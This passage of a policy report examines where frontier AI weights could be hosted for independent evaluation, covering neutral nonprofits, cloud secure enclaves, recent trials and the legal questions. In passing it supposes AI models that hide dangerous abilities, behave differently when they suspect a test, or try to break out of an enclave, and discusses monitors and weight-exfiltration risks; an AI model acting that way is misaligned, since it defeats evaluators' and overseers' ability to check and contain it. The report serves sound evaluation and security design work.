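| AVERI | Studies how outside audits should work, and runs pilots | None |
| METR | Evaluates models, partly inside developers' offices | None |

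When Google tested an enclave with one of its own models, OpenMined supplied the software and AVERI judged the model's replies, but the machines belonged to Google Cloud. Trask and colleagues, who ran that test, knew of no outside evaluator that had received a readable copy of frontier weights so it could keep its test questions secret. Evaluators may have had copies for other reasons. Trask and colleagues add that access to weights tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

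### What NDIF can and cannot do

NDIF is the nearest thing to a neutral host. Northeastern University developed it, and it runs on computers at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. The US National Science Foundation awarded Northeastern $9 million for the project, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Use is free, but NDIF limits the publicly funded machines to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to its *The Fabric*.

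*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the sharing works. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer using NNsight. This tool turns the code into a list of operations, such as reading one layer or changing three activations, and sends the list to a machine where the model is already loaded. There, NDIF inserts the operations into the model's computation and returns the values the researcher asked to keep. The operations do not permanently change the shared model, so many teams can use one copy. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon runs whatever code its users write, so each user needs a separate copy.

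There is demand for such a service even when the weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Better open models existed, but running them takes a lot of hardware and engineering.

NDIF has not had to keep its models secret, however. If a user saves enough activations to reconstruct a layer of Llama, nobody loses anything, because Meta has already published the weights. A closed model would need an output reviewer or a strict limit on downloads. It might also need bigger machines. *Cracking open AI's black box*, an unofficial copy of NDIF's home page, lists one computer with eight H200 chips and six with four older A40 chips each. The H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama-3.1-405B,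 the largest model on NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. The weights of the most powerful closed models take up several terabytes.

David Bau, a researcher at Northeastern, proposed extending NDIF, the NSF service, to closed models. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) describes a network of hosts, some with technical protection against theft and some trusted as "disinterested third parties". NDIF would be the first neutral host. Bau would cap outgoing data so tightly that stealing a very large model would use up the combined bandwidth of every user for months or years. More than two years later, NDIF still offers only open models.

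### Why a neutral site is attractive

A shared site would require far fewer legal agreements, which are one of the main obstacles to enclave work. Five developers and 20 evaluation teams could need 100 separate agreements to work with one another, but only 25 if each signed once with a common host. Someone would still have to review the code for each project. A team could also run the same test on several companies' models under the same conditions.

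Today the choice is between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of independent evaluators with little access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much deeper access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks, and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the target model it could see.

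- To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
- To detect whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to another input, access to internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four open-weight language models, one layer of internal access gave most of the benefit.

The first two tasks used small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. But the results suggest that a nonprofit should not hold weights for every audit. For some questions, it would do more good by paying for queries and computing power.

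A neutral nonprofit could also apply one set of admission rules. Hurel and colleagues want several kinds of organisation to jointly govern a framework for secure access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes vetting researchers for access to powerful models much as they are vetted for the medical databases UK Biobank and dbGaP, with sandboxes for work that does not require the raw weights. A researcher could then pass one background check instead of persuading each developer separately.

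A central gatekeeper can be slow, though. *ReLEAF* (2026), a design for sharing sensitive data, notes that staff at traditional secure research centres review each applicant's plan by hand, and that researchers often wait months for access. The design would check who the researchers are, skip advance review of their plans, and rely on software restrictions and a review of the results. That suits interpretability research, where plans change as the work goes on. It also relies more heavily on the output reviewer, who could not undo a mistake that let the weights out.

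### Could governments charter an international body?

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe two bodies that might hold or use advanced models. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER, would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to developers' models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or build advanced AI and share it among countries. They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear fuel bank as one precedent for the Collaborative.

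The fuel bank is an imperfect comparison because a thief can copy weights and leave the original in place, whereas inspectors can find out whether uranium is missing by weighing it. Ho and colleagues recognise that participants in a Safety Project might copy a model, and that developers might therefore refuse adequate access. They suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information, and using older models for some research on model internals.

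Ho and colleagues also warn that such a project could draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models. Researchers may understand a system better when they work beside the people training it, and the companies need safety experts of their own. They suggest offering company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles.

The objection is much stronger against a new CERN than against an enclave. A research centre has to recruit permanent staff, whereas an enclave can host a university team for three weeks. Most of the people an enclave serves do not work for developers anyway. An enclave would do harm if developers used it as an excuse to end embedded visits, because METR could not have found the holes in Anthropic's monitoring system from one.

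A public charter could also keep any one government from controlling the host. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that several governments should appoint and remove board members of its proposed "auditor of auditors", and that many seats should go to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. That body would not store weights, but the same kind of board would suit a custodian. The paper also calls for secure environments in which the developer cannot watch or influence the tests. It does not settle who should run these environments, but it points to test sites that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions.

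### Who would pay for it?

AVERI's funding gives an idea of what donors currently provide. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to pay for 14 staff for two years, according to a summary of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* says that no single donor provides most of its money. The donors include several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have offered free use of their models.

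Those ties are modest and AVERI discloses them. A custodian would need much more money, and the developers are the obvious source. If they paid voluntarily, one of them could stop after a damaging report. An endowment would prevent this, but it would have to be large. At a 4% annual return, $250 million would produce $10 million a year.

A compulsory industry levy is more realistic if legislators will pass one. The law could set each company's share by a fixed formula, so that no developer could bargain over it. Even then, the host would depend on a few payers. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that other industries consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Staying below 15% would take at least seven developers paying equal shares, and there may not be seven important enough to include. Public money could make up the difference, but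 the host would then depend partly on the state.

### Could it keep out a hostile state?

A nonprofit of AVERI's size could not hold weights for everyone. Staffing the two round-the-clock posts in the draft SL5 standard would alone take about ten people, and AVERI planned for 14 staff. In its summary *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI notes that outside evaluators in general have tight resources and that current TEEs are not practical for the largest models.

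The nonprofit could rent space in a building that someone else already guards, as NDIF uses NCSA's computers. This would cost far less than building a secure site, but the landlord would become the host. Renting from a national laboratory would expose the nonprofit to the government again, and renting from a cloud company might expose it to a developer.

A nonprofit could also host work it cannot read by leaving the keys with others, as the Swiss center CSCS plans to do with patient records. *Beyond Pre-Training* notes that the CSCS design still needs outside certification. Anyone who stole files from the nonprofit's storage would get only encrypted data, but the nonprofit would still need guards and tamper-resistant enclosures to protect the TEE during a session. Until it could afford them, it would do better to start with older models, whose theft would matter less.

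### Could it bear the loss after a leak?

If a frontier model leaked, the developer's loss could be hundreds of times the nonprofit's budget. A contract could make the nonprofit liable for the full loss, but the developer would recover very little before the nonprofit went bankrupt. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a similar problem for auditors, which have far less money than developers or insurers. It predicts that some auditors will turn down the riskiest systems, where outside assessment is most useful.

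The state could cover losses above a fixed amount, or the developer could agree to bear them. Either arrangement would keep the nonprofit solvent after an accident. But a host that pays little for a leak has less financial reason to prevent one, so the coverage should depend on regular inspections and end if the host ignores the agreed rules. A government that provided coverage would probably want a say in those rules. Compensation also can't make leaked weights secret again, so developers have reason to care more about the site's security than about the host's finances.

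### Does pooling rivals' weights make a richer target?

A thief who broke into a shared site could get several companies' models at once. The table compares a shared site with five separate hosts, each holding one model. The percentages are invented, and the first row assumes the risks are independent.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a theft at each site | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of models stolen a year |
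|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate hosts | 1% | 4.9% | 0.05 |
| One shared host, equally secure | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |
| One shared host that attracts more attacks | 2% | 2% | 0.10 |
| One shared host with better defences | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.025 |

Pooling five companies' weights does not raise the average loss if the shared site is as hard to rob as each separate one. Thefts become rarer, but each is a disaster for all five companies. However, a shared site is also worth more effort to attack. Five companies can pay for better defences together than one can alone, so whether pooling is safer depends on whether the stronger defences outweigh the extra effort from attackers. Nobody knows this in advance, and a cautious developer would assume that attackers will notice the bigger prize.

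The host could limit how much an attacker could steal at once by holding one developer's model at a time and deleting it before the next arrived. That would rule out testing rival models side by side, but a team could still repeat the same test on each in turn. If the site had to hold several, each should have its own machines and its own key, which the developer or another outside party would keep.

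Rival developers would also worry about what the host's staff learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that information can spread between companies that share an auditor. It describes "clean teams", people who may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. A host could assign a different team to each developer, though it would need more staff.

The nonprofit could avoid most of these dangers by holding no weights. SafeInsights, a hub for education research, works this way with student records, according to *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026). Each organisation keeps its data in its own enclave. Researchers send in their code, and the organisation reviews it, runs it and checks the results before returning them. A similar hub for AI would give researchers a common way to apply for access while the weights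 stayed with the developers. But each developer would approve the tests of its own model and decide which results could leave. The hub would have to take over at least the review of results to make the evaluators more independent.

### Who should decide which evaluators get in?

A nonprofit that evaluates models should not also control other evaluators' access to the weights, because it competes with them for donors, specialists and contracts with developers. Suppose the host has published a finding that a model is safe, and another group asks to test the model again with a new method. The host could protect its reputation by refusing, so even an honest refusal would look suspicious. If it admitted the group, it could learn the method before anyone else.

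This would be a problem for METR, whose main work is evaluation, and for AVERI too if its pilots grew. Brundage writes that AVERI is "not trying to be the auditors exactly", but its staff judged the model's replies in the Google test. AVERI also helped write AEF-1, the standard on evaluators' working conditions. If it also ran the only shared site, one organisation would write the rules, decide who could work under them and compete with the people it admitted.

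The simplest safeguard is a charter that bans the host from evaluating models, selling advice to developers or taking a share of evaluators' fees. Its admissions panel should exclude anyone who works for a developer or an applicant, and members should wait a year or two after leaving the panel before joining either. The panel could judge the research plan before it learned the team's name, and a separate office could do the security check. If more qualified teams applied than the machines could serve, a lottery would be harder to manipulate than a ranking. The host should publish how many teams it refused and why, so that outsiders can see whether it keeps refusing critics of a particular developer.

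The charter would also have to give the nonprofit some power over the machines. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* points out that an enclave controlled by two parties is still closed, because only those two can approve its use. If the developer can veto every project, it can turn away anyone the admissions panel accepts, however fair the panel is. Developers could instead agree in advance to accept any team that passes the security check and any project within a published scope. They could still object on security grounds, and someone outside both the developer and the host would rule on each objection by a fixed deadline.

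## Can a commercial cloud host weights it is not allowed to see?

A commercial cloud already has the guarded buildings, chips and round-the-clock staff that a nonprofit would have to rent. It also has experience hosting other companies' closed models. For example, elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft by November 2025. But a cloud that sells access to a closed model can usually access the weights. To host an enclave, it would have to run a model whose weights it could not read, and let outsiders study more than the model's replies.

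### How clouds hold closed models today

Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to models from several developers. According to Amazon's documentation, the Bedrock team keeps each developer's model in accounts it owns and runs, with a separate account for each developer in each region. Developers cannot enter these accounts, so they do not see customers' prompts or the model's replies. Customers send prompts through an interface and do not have access to the model files. Microsoft similarly runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers on its own machines, separately from OpenAI's own services.

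These arrangements keep customers away from the weights and developers away from customers' data. Internal rules, access controls and contracts limit which of the cloud's own staff can reach the weights, but the developer has to trust the cloud to enforce them. Developers accept this because hosting brings in revenue, and because a cloud that leaked one developer's model would struggle to attract other developers.

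All three clouds also sell TEEs, which can reduce the need for that trust. Microsoft's confidential inferencing service runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model and its software, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Google's TEE service is Confidential Space. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves that loads a model, test code and test questions into a TEE and posts the signed results to a public registry. Users could then check that the model they are talking to passed the tests.

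A developer needs to ask what such a product protects. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic can shield the user's data, the model or both, and a service built to hide customers' prompts does not necessarily hide the weights from the cloud. It also matters who made the hardware:

| Arrangement | Can the customer or evaluator reach the weights? | Can the cloud's staff reach them? |
|---|---|---|
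| Ordinary hosting, as on Bedrock | No | Some could, subject to the cloud's own controls |
| TEE on another company's chips, such as Intel's and NVIDIA's | No | Only with the chipmaker's help, a flaw in the protection or a physical attack |
| TEE on the cloud's own hardware, such as Amazon's Nitro | No | The cloud is also the hardware maker, so it would not need another company's help |

A developer using Nitro has to trust Amazon alone, because Amazon both designs the hardware and runs the cloud. If the chipmaker were a separate company, the two would have to collude to break the TEE, which is the usual argument for using one. Amazon does have a strong commercial reason to keep its hardware trustworthy.

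Hardware also limits which models can move. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, did not support confidential computing as of October 2025, according to elsiejang1. A developer whose model runs on chips without this protection would first have to get the model working on chips that have it.

### Three trials

Outside evaluators have used cloud enclaves in at least three trials, which differ most in whose model they used and how much of it the evaluators could see.

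| | GPT-2 pilot (2024) | Gemini tests (August 2026) | Tinfoil demonstration (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The UK's institute, AISI | AVERI; Singapore's AI safety institute | Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank |
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed | GLM-5.1, with weights anyone can download |
| Host | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud | Tinfoil |
| Chips | NVIDIA H100 | One NVIDIA H100 | Eight NVIDIA H200s |
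| What the evaluator could study | Replies | Replies | Activations |
| Could the host have read the weights anyway? | Yes, they were public | Yes, Google owned them | Yes, they were public |

No cloud held weights that were secret from it in any of the three trials. The trials are useful evidence about the technology, but they leave open whether a commercial cloud can host weights it is not allowed to see.

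### The pilot with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of the method by OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of public biology questions and answers from CAMEL-bio in place of the government's secret ones.

Anthropic and AISI each set up a server to hold their own asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test against the mock versions, so the code could be ready before either side exposed anything. Both sides then read the code and the rules for using it, checked the hardware's attestation and approved the run. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave through encrypted channels. The enclave returned the result only to the researcher, then shut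 down.

With everybody on one call, writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing and approving a test that had only five questions and used a model neither side needed to protect. (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.)

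At that rate, a research team that changed its analysis ten times in a day would spend almost four and a half hours on approvals. Repeat approvals would probably go faster. But interpretability research often involves many small changes, and a real developer's lawyers and security staff would review code more closely if it would access real weights.

The pilot showed that a company and a government body could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. It was a much weaker test of secrecy. The researcher could see the whole architecture of GPT-2, which the developer of a closed model would want to hide. The enclave also ran one small model, whereas a large model needs many chips. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips could leak information about the model, and that researchers still had to study the problem.

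### Google's model on Google's cloud

The Gemini tests were the first to use real secrets on both sides. Google announced them on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The post compares a developer who can read the test prompts to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. The prompts may end up in the training data of the developer's next model, by accident or on purpose, and a good score then means little.

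Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong signs that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. Contracts and promises not to keep logs can reduce the risk of leaks, but the evaluator cannot check whether they worked.

AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

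Google streamed the weights into a TEE on a single 80 GB H100. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of code from each side. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

Trask and colleagues report that the method ran but give no safety scores, so the tests add nothing to what the public knows about Gemini's behaviour. The model was also an easy choice, because a thief would have gained little from an old, small model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, and by March 2026 the company had published results for a successor in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026). Starting with such a model was sensible, but Google's willingness to do so is weak evidence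 that it would use the same method for an unreleased one.

The weights never left Google. Google DeepMind made the model and Google Cloud ran the machines, so Google was not trusting an outside host. The trial tested whether the evaluators' prompts could be kept secret from Google, which owned the building, the computers and the cloud software around the TEE.

### What could the evaluators check for themselves?

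AVERI and Singapore's institute had to rely on attestation to know that Google could not read their prompts. Trask and colleagues openly acknowledge its gaps.

The design lets a developer hide code only if the code sticks to an approved list of functions. The software that ran Gemini relied on proprietary functions that were not on any such list, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering. As a result, some of the code in the enclave was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.

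A subtler problem is that outsiders cannot check for themselves that the operating system matches its source code. The fingerprint in a chip's attestation is a long number. To find out which program it stands for, an outsider needs to build the program from its public source code and get the same number. Google publishes the source and the expected fingerprints for Confidential Space, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes a private signing key that only Google has, so nobody else can reproduce the build exactly. The evaluators could confirm that the machine was running the software Google had published, but they could not rebuild that software to confirm that it matched the source.

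Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so an evaluator who doubted Google would still have been relying on Google's own verification. Intel and NVIDIA, which made the processors, were the main outside companies in the chain.

People with ties to Google also did much of the work. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google affiliations, including the first author, who also lists OpenMined. OpenMined thanks Google and Microsoft for early funding of PySyft, but credits Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, with multi-year support for its evaluation work.

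None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts. It would have gained very little from reading them and risked serious embarrassment. But if such a test decided whether a company could release a model worth billions, the company would have a good reason to want the questions. Before anyone uses the method for that, someone other than the developer should verify the attestation and rebuild the software. Trask and colleagues point out that many people can share the work of rebuilding. Anyone who gets a different fingerprint can expose the substitution by publishing it.

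### Pour Demain's design for reading internals

The GPT-2 pilot and the Gemini tests only ran prompts, which an evaluator could have done through an ordinary interface if it had been willing to show the developer its questions. The main reason to use an enclave is to allow white-box access, and Apollo Research warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control.

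Pour Demain's design deals with this. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had set out the problem of giving evaluators a view of a model's internals without a security disaster. The later design puts the model in a TEE and gives the evaluator a fixed set of instruments. McCann-Sayles and Verma list four:

- *Activation capture* copies the model's intermediate values while it processes a prompt.
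- *Representation steering* changes those values to see how the replies change. A team might weaken the internal sign that the model suspects a test, for example, and see whether it then behaves worse.
- *Expert-routing analysis* applies to models that send each word or word fragment to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. It records which parts the model used.
- *Input gradients* show how a small change to the input would alter the output, which helps find the words that the model is reacting to.

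This is a large part of the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues call AL3, but it leaves out fine-tuning.

The instruments never give evaluators direct access to the weights, but an evaluator could still reconstruct a layer from enough saved activations, so the design needs controls on what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar system, in which a standard interface exposes the signals and a "governed egress pipeline" limits how much anyone could extract. It also proposes three ways to deploy the system. Each divides trust differently, so a developer who refuses one might accept another.

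The standard interface should also shorten approvals. If a developer has already agreed to the four instruments and their output limits, its staff can concentrate on what a new experiment would release instead of checking the whole program for anything it might do.

### The demonstration on Tinfoil

The company Tinfoil rents out TEEs. In June 2026 it reported that Pour Demain had run the open model GLM-5.1 on its platform using vllm-lens, an AISI tool that copies out activations as each layer runs. GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2, so it needed eight chips. The researchers also demonstrated the controls on access. The work ran about a third slower than without the hardware protection.

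This is the best evidence so far that outsiders could read the internals of a very large model in a rented enclave. The demonstration used existing chips and a free tool that had not been designed for TEEs. The remaining objection is that GLM-5.1's weights are public, so a mistake in the output controls would have harmed nobody. Showing that the instruments work is also easier than stopping a determined evaluator from using them to copy the model out piece by piece.

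Tinfoil supplied the platform and wrote the account quoted here, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But it is not known as a developer of large AI models, which makes it a more natural host than Google or Amazon for their rivals' weights, if it can match the two companies' physical security.

The groups behind the three trials have since started working together. Alejandro Tlaie, who did Pour Demain's research, has led OpenMined's work on AI audits since September 2026. The two organisations presented a proposal for a European pilot at an event in Brussels on 16 November, according to OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026). The programme included officials from the EU's AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act. A pilot that gave access to a closed model's activations would fill the biggest gap, but a developer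 would have to volunteer the model.

### How far can the hardware be trusted?

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says that the technology has known vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but can make attacks by the host or by other customers harder. ANSSI treats it as one layer of defence among several and concludes that it is not sufficient to secure a whole system. The agency also asks cloud providers to let users verify every piece of software that the protection depends on, a standard the Gemini tests did not meet.

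The cloud provider's guards, staff checks and locked cages therefore still matter to a developer. A large cloud provider has good physical security, but it also employs engineers who would know how to attack the hardware.

A TEE also depends on cryptography at several points, some more critical than others. An attacker who could forge the chip's signature could pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine TEE, and the key holder's system would send it the key to the weights. If the method for setting up encrypted connections were weak, an attacker who had recorded the weights in transit might be able to read them later. A developer could send the weights on encrypted drives instead, and ask the chipmaker which algorithms its signatures use and how quickly it could replace them. Replacing them may take longer than it would for a website, because the chip derives its signing key from secrets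 the manufacturer burned into it.

### A host that cannot watch the model

Hiding the model from the cloud host makes the model harder to contain. If the protection works, the host's staff can't read the model's prompts, replies or activations. They can see only how much computing it uses and what traffic leaves the machine. To them, a model trying to break out through a permitted connection might look like an evaluator running a large experiment.

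Trask and colleagues speculate that the TEE could halt the machine if a model altered its own weights or test environment, because the software's fingerprint would no longer match. That would be a valuable safeguard, but the system they describe takes fingerprints as each layer of software loads. To catch a change made an hour into a session, it would need to keep measuring the running system, which is harder.

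A simpler answer is to put a monitor inside the enclave. The developer and the evaluator would approve its code along with everything else in the enclave, and it could end the session or send the cloud an alarm without revealing the content. Combined with a ban on outside connections, this would let the host act without reading the research. Someone would still have to decide what triggers the alarm, since a team that deliberately trains a model to misbehave would repeatedly set off a badly designed one.

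### The cloud's other interests

The large clouds have a stake in how evaluations turn out. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all make their own models, so each would be hosting a competitor. They also own parts of the companies whose models they host. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google has also invested in it. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure.

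Suppose an outside team working on Amazon's machines found that a Claude model was hiding dangerous abilities. The finding could reduce the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic and put off customers who use Claude through Bedrock. Amazon might be pleased by the same finding about a Google model. A cloud provider therefore has reasons to want some research to succeed and some to fail, depending on the model.

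A working TEE blocks the most obvious ways to act on those interests. The cloud can't read the results before the evaluator does, copy a rival's weights or secretly change the test. It can still learn who visited, when, and how much computing they used. That alone might be sensitive, because a competitor could infer from heavy use of an enclave a month before a launch that a new model was nearly ready.

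The cloud's main remaining power is over supply. It sets the price, decides who gets scarce chips and can cancel an account for breaking its terms of service. A university team that wants eight chips for six weeks is a tiny customer, and the developer it is studying may be one of the cloud's largest. If both want the same machines, the cloud has a commercial reason to favor the developer, even if it has nothing against the evaluators.

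A contract can help with this. The evaluators, or whoever funds them, could reserve the machines and fix the price before the cloud knows which model they will study. The contract could allow the cloud to end a session only for a security emergency or a breach that it explains in writing. It should also entitle the evaluators to move their work elsewhere, which is realistic only if the enclave's software runs on more than one cloud. Foreign governments' access to data held by these companies raises further legal problems.

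Using several clouds would give each provider less control, but it is difficult to find a provider without a stake in an AI developer. Anthropic, for example, has ties to all three of the largest cloud providers. A smaller host such as Tinfoil may have fewer conflicts of interest, but also less money to defend against an attack or absorb the loss of a large customer.

Even a neutral cloud would not give evaluators a right of access. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* says that in OpenMined's trials the model's owner could refuse any research question. It suggests that legislation should fill this gap, and cites the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had approved. A similar law for AI could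 let a public body approve projects while the cloud only supplied the machines.

### A trial that would settle more

The next trial should put a closed model, even an old one, on a cloud that its developer does not own. If Google let outsiders study Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on Microsoft's machines, it would have to rely on a rival being unable to read the weights, which it did not have to do in August. The evaluators should be able to read activations, and a company with no stake in either Google or Microsoft should verify the attestation.

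The organisers could test the defence against theft by loading an open model, treating it as secret and offering a large reward to anyone who could extract it. One group of attackers would have the evaluators' instruments, and another would have the same access as the cloud's administrators. Because the weights are public, the organisers could measure how much had leaked by comparing what the attackers recovered with the original. A developer deciding whether to send a valuable model would learn more from that measurement than from another session in which nobody tried to steal anything.

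## Whose law reaches the weights, and who pays if they leak?

Who may order a host to hand something over, and who pays after a theft, depends on the law that governs the host. Encryption can stop a cloud's staff from reading a model, but it does not settle either question. Most of the relevant statutes are older than large AI models, and courts have had few chances to apply them to weights. Some of the answers below are therefore predictions, based on how courts have treated drug formulas, source code and other business secrets.

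### Does depositing the weights weaken the trade secret?

Developers protect their weights mainly as trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if it is valuable because competitors do not know it and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. EU and British law apply much the same test. The measures don't have to be perfect. An owner can share a secret with people who have a duty to protect it, but the US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who shares it with people under no such duty loses the property right in it.

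Depositing weights with any of the five hosts would therefore not end the developer's claim, provided everyone with access had a duty of confidence. But a university's signature may not bind its doctoral students, because many of them are not employees, and a repair company's technician may never have signed anything. If the case came to court, the other side would also ask why a company that kept its weights on an isolated network in-house had accepted weaker security elsewhere. A TEE would help the developer answer, because the attestation records show which software had access to the readable copy.

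The developer's own site is the easiest choice to defend in court, since only the visiting evaluators need new agreements. A commercial cloud is also fairly easy to defend, because leading developers already use clouds and a court would struggle to call common industry practice unreasonable. A new nonprofit couldn't cite such a practice and would need to document its security more carefully.

Criminal law helps protect weights held at a government institute. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate and older statute, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and dismissal. But the Act doesn't list the staff of a laboratory contractor, such as the company that runs Los Alamos, among the people it covers, so a developer should get the same duty written into a contract.

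After a leak, the developer could sue the thief and anyone who knowingly took the stolen weights, but the weights would no longer be a trade secret once thousands of strangers had downloaded them.

### What could the public request from a government host?

Anyone of any nationality can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Weights deposited with CAISI under a written promise of secrecy should easily meet that test.

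An exemption only allows an agency to withhold a record, but the Trade Secrets Act generally forbids agencies to release records that contain business secrets. Agencies must also normally warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to block the release.

A developer can get further protection from a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract between a federal laboratory and a company. Both NIST and the national laboratories can sign one. The laboratory must not disclose trade secrets that the company brings to the project. The agency can also keep the project's results confidential for up to five years if they would have counted as business secrets had the company supplied them.

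This second protection could keep evaluators' findings from the public. If an outside team at a national laboratory finds that a model hides its abilities during tests, the developer could argue that the finding is confidential business information, and the agency could agree to withhold it until the model is obsolete. An outside team should insist on a clause that excludes its findings from the five-year protection.

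FOIA could also help the public. Exemption 4 protects information obtained from a company, so in a report written by CAISI's own staff it covers only the parts that would reveal the developer's secrets. A journalist could request the rest, even if the centre had stopped publishing its research. The agency might still withhold it as classified or as part of an unfinished internal debate. The journalist would have no equivalent right to request reports from a private host.

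At Los Alamos, Department of Energy rules extend FOIA to a contractor's records if the contract makes them government property. Britain's AISI is subject to the UK Freedom of Information Act, which exempts information received in confidence. The Act's exemption for commercial interests applies only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

### What could a court get from a private host?

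FOIA does not cover nonprofits or cloud companies, but a nonprofit that rents machines from a state university, as NDIF does, may come under that state's public records law. Private hosts face a greater risk from lawsuits between other parties. In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery, and can subpoena outsiders who may have it.

Copyright holders suing a developer might subpoena an enclave's host for its logs, or for a study of what the model had memorised. The host could ask the judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena because complying would expose trade secrets. Judges often order a restricted inspection instead, as they have with source code in patent cases. If the judge wanted the weights themselves examined, the developer would be the obvious source, since it is already a party to the case and has the key.

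The evaluators' notes are more exposed to legal demands than the weights, because the enclave may hold the only copy of the notes. A promise of confidentiality offers limited protection. Researchers at Boston College promised to keep their recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland secret until the speakers died. When British police wanted some of the recordings for a murder investigation, the US government issued subpoenas on their behalf, and a federal appeals court upheld the subpoenas in 2012. Employees who speak to evaluators about a developer's safety problems should know that a court could one day read the notes.

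A host can reduce this risk by keeping less data, for example by deleting evaluators' working files after an agreed period, as long as it suspends deletion once it expects a lawsuit. It also cannot hand over a readable copy of encrypted data if it has never held the key.

### When does letting a foreigner in count as an export?

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. US citizens, US permanent residents and refugees who have been granted protection are not foreign persons. A developer who lets a French student in Boston read controlled source code needs a licence if sending the code to France would require one.

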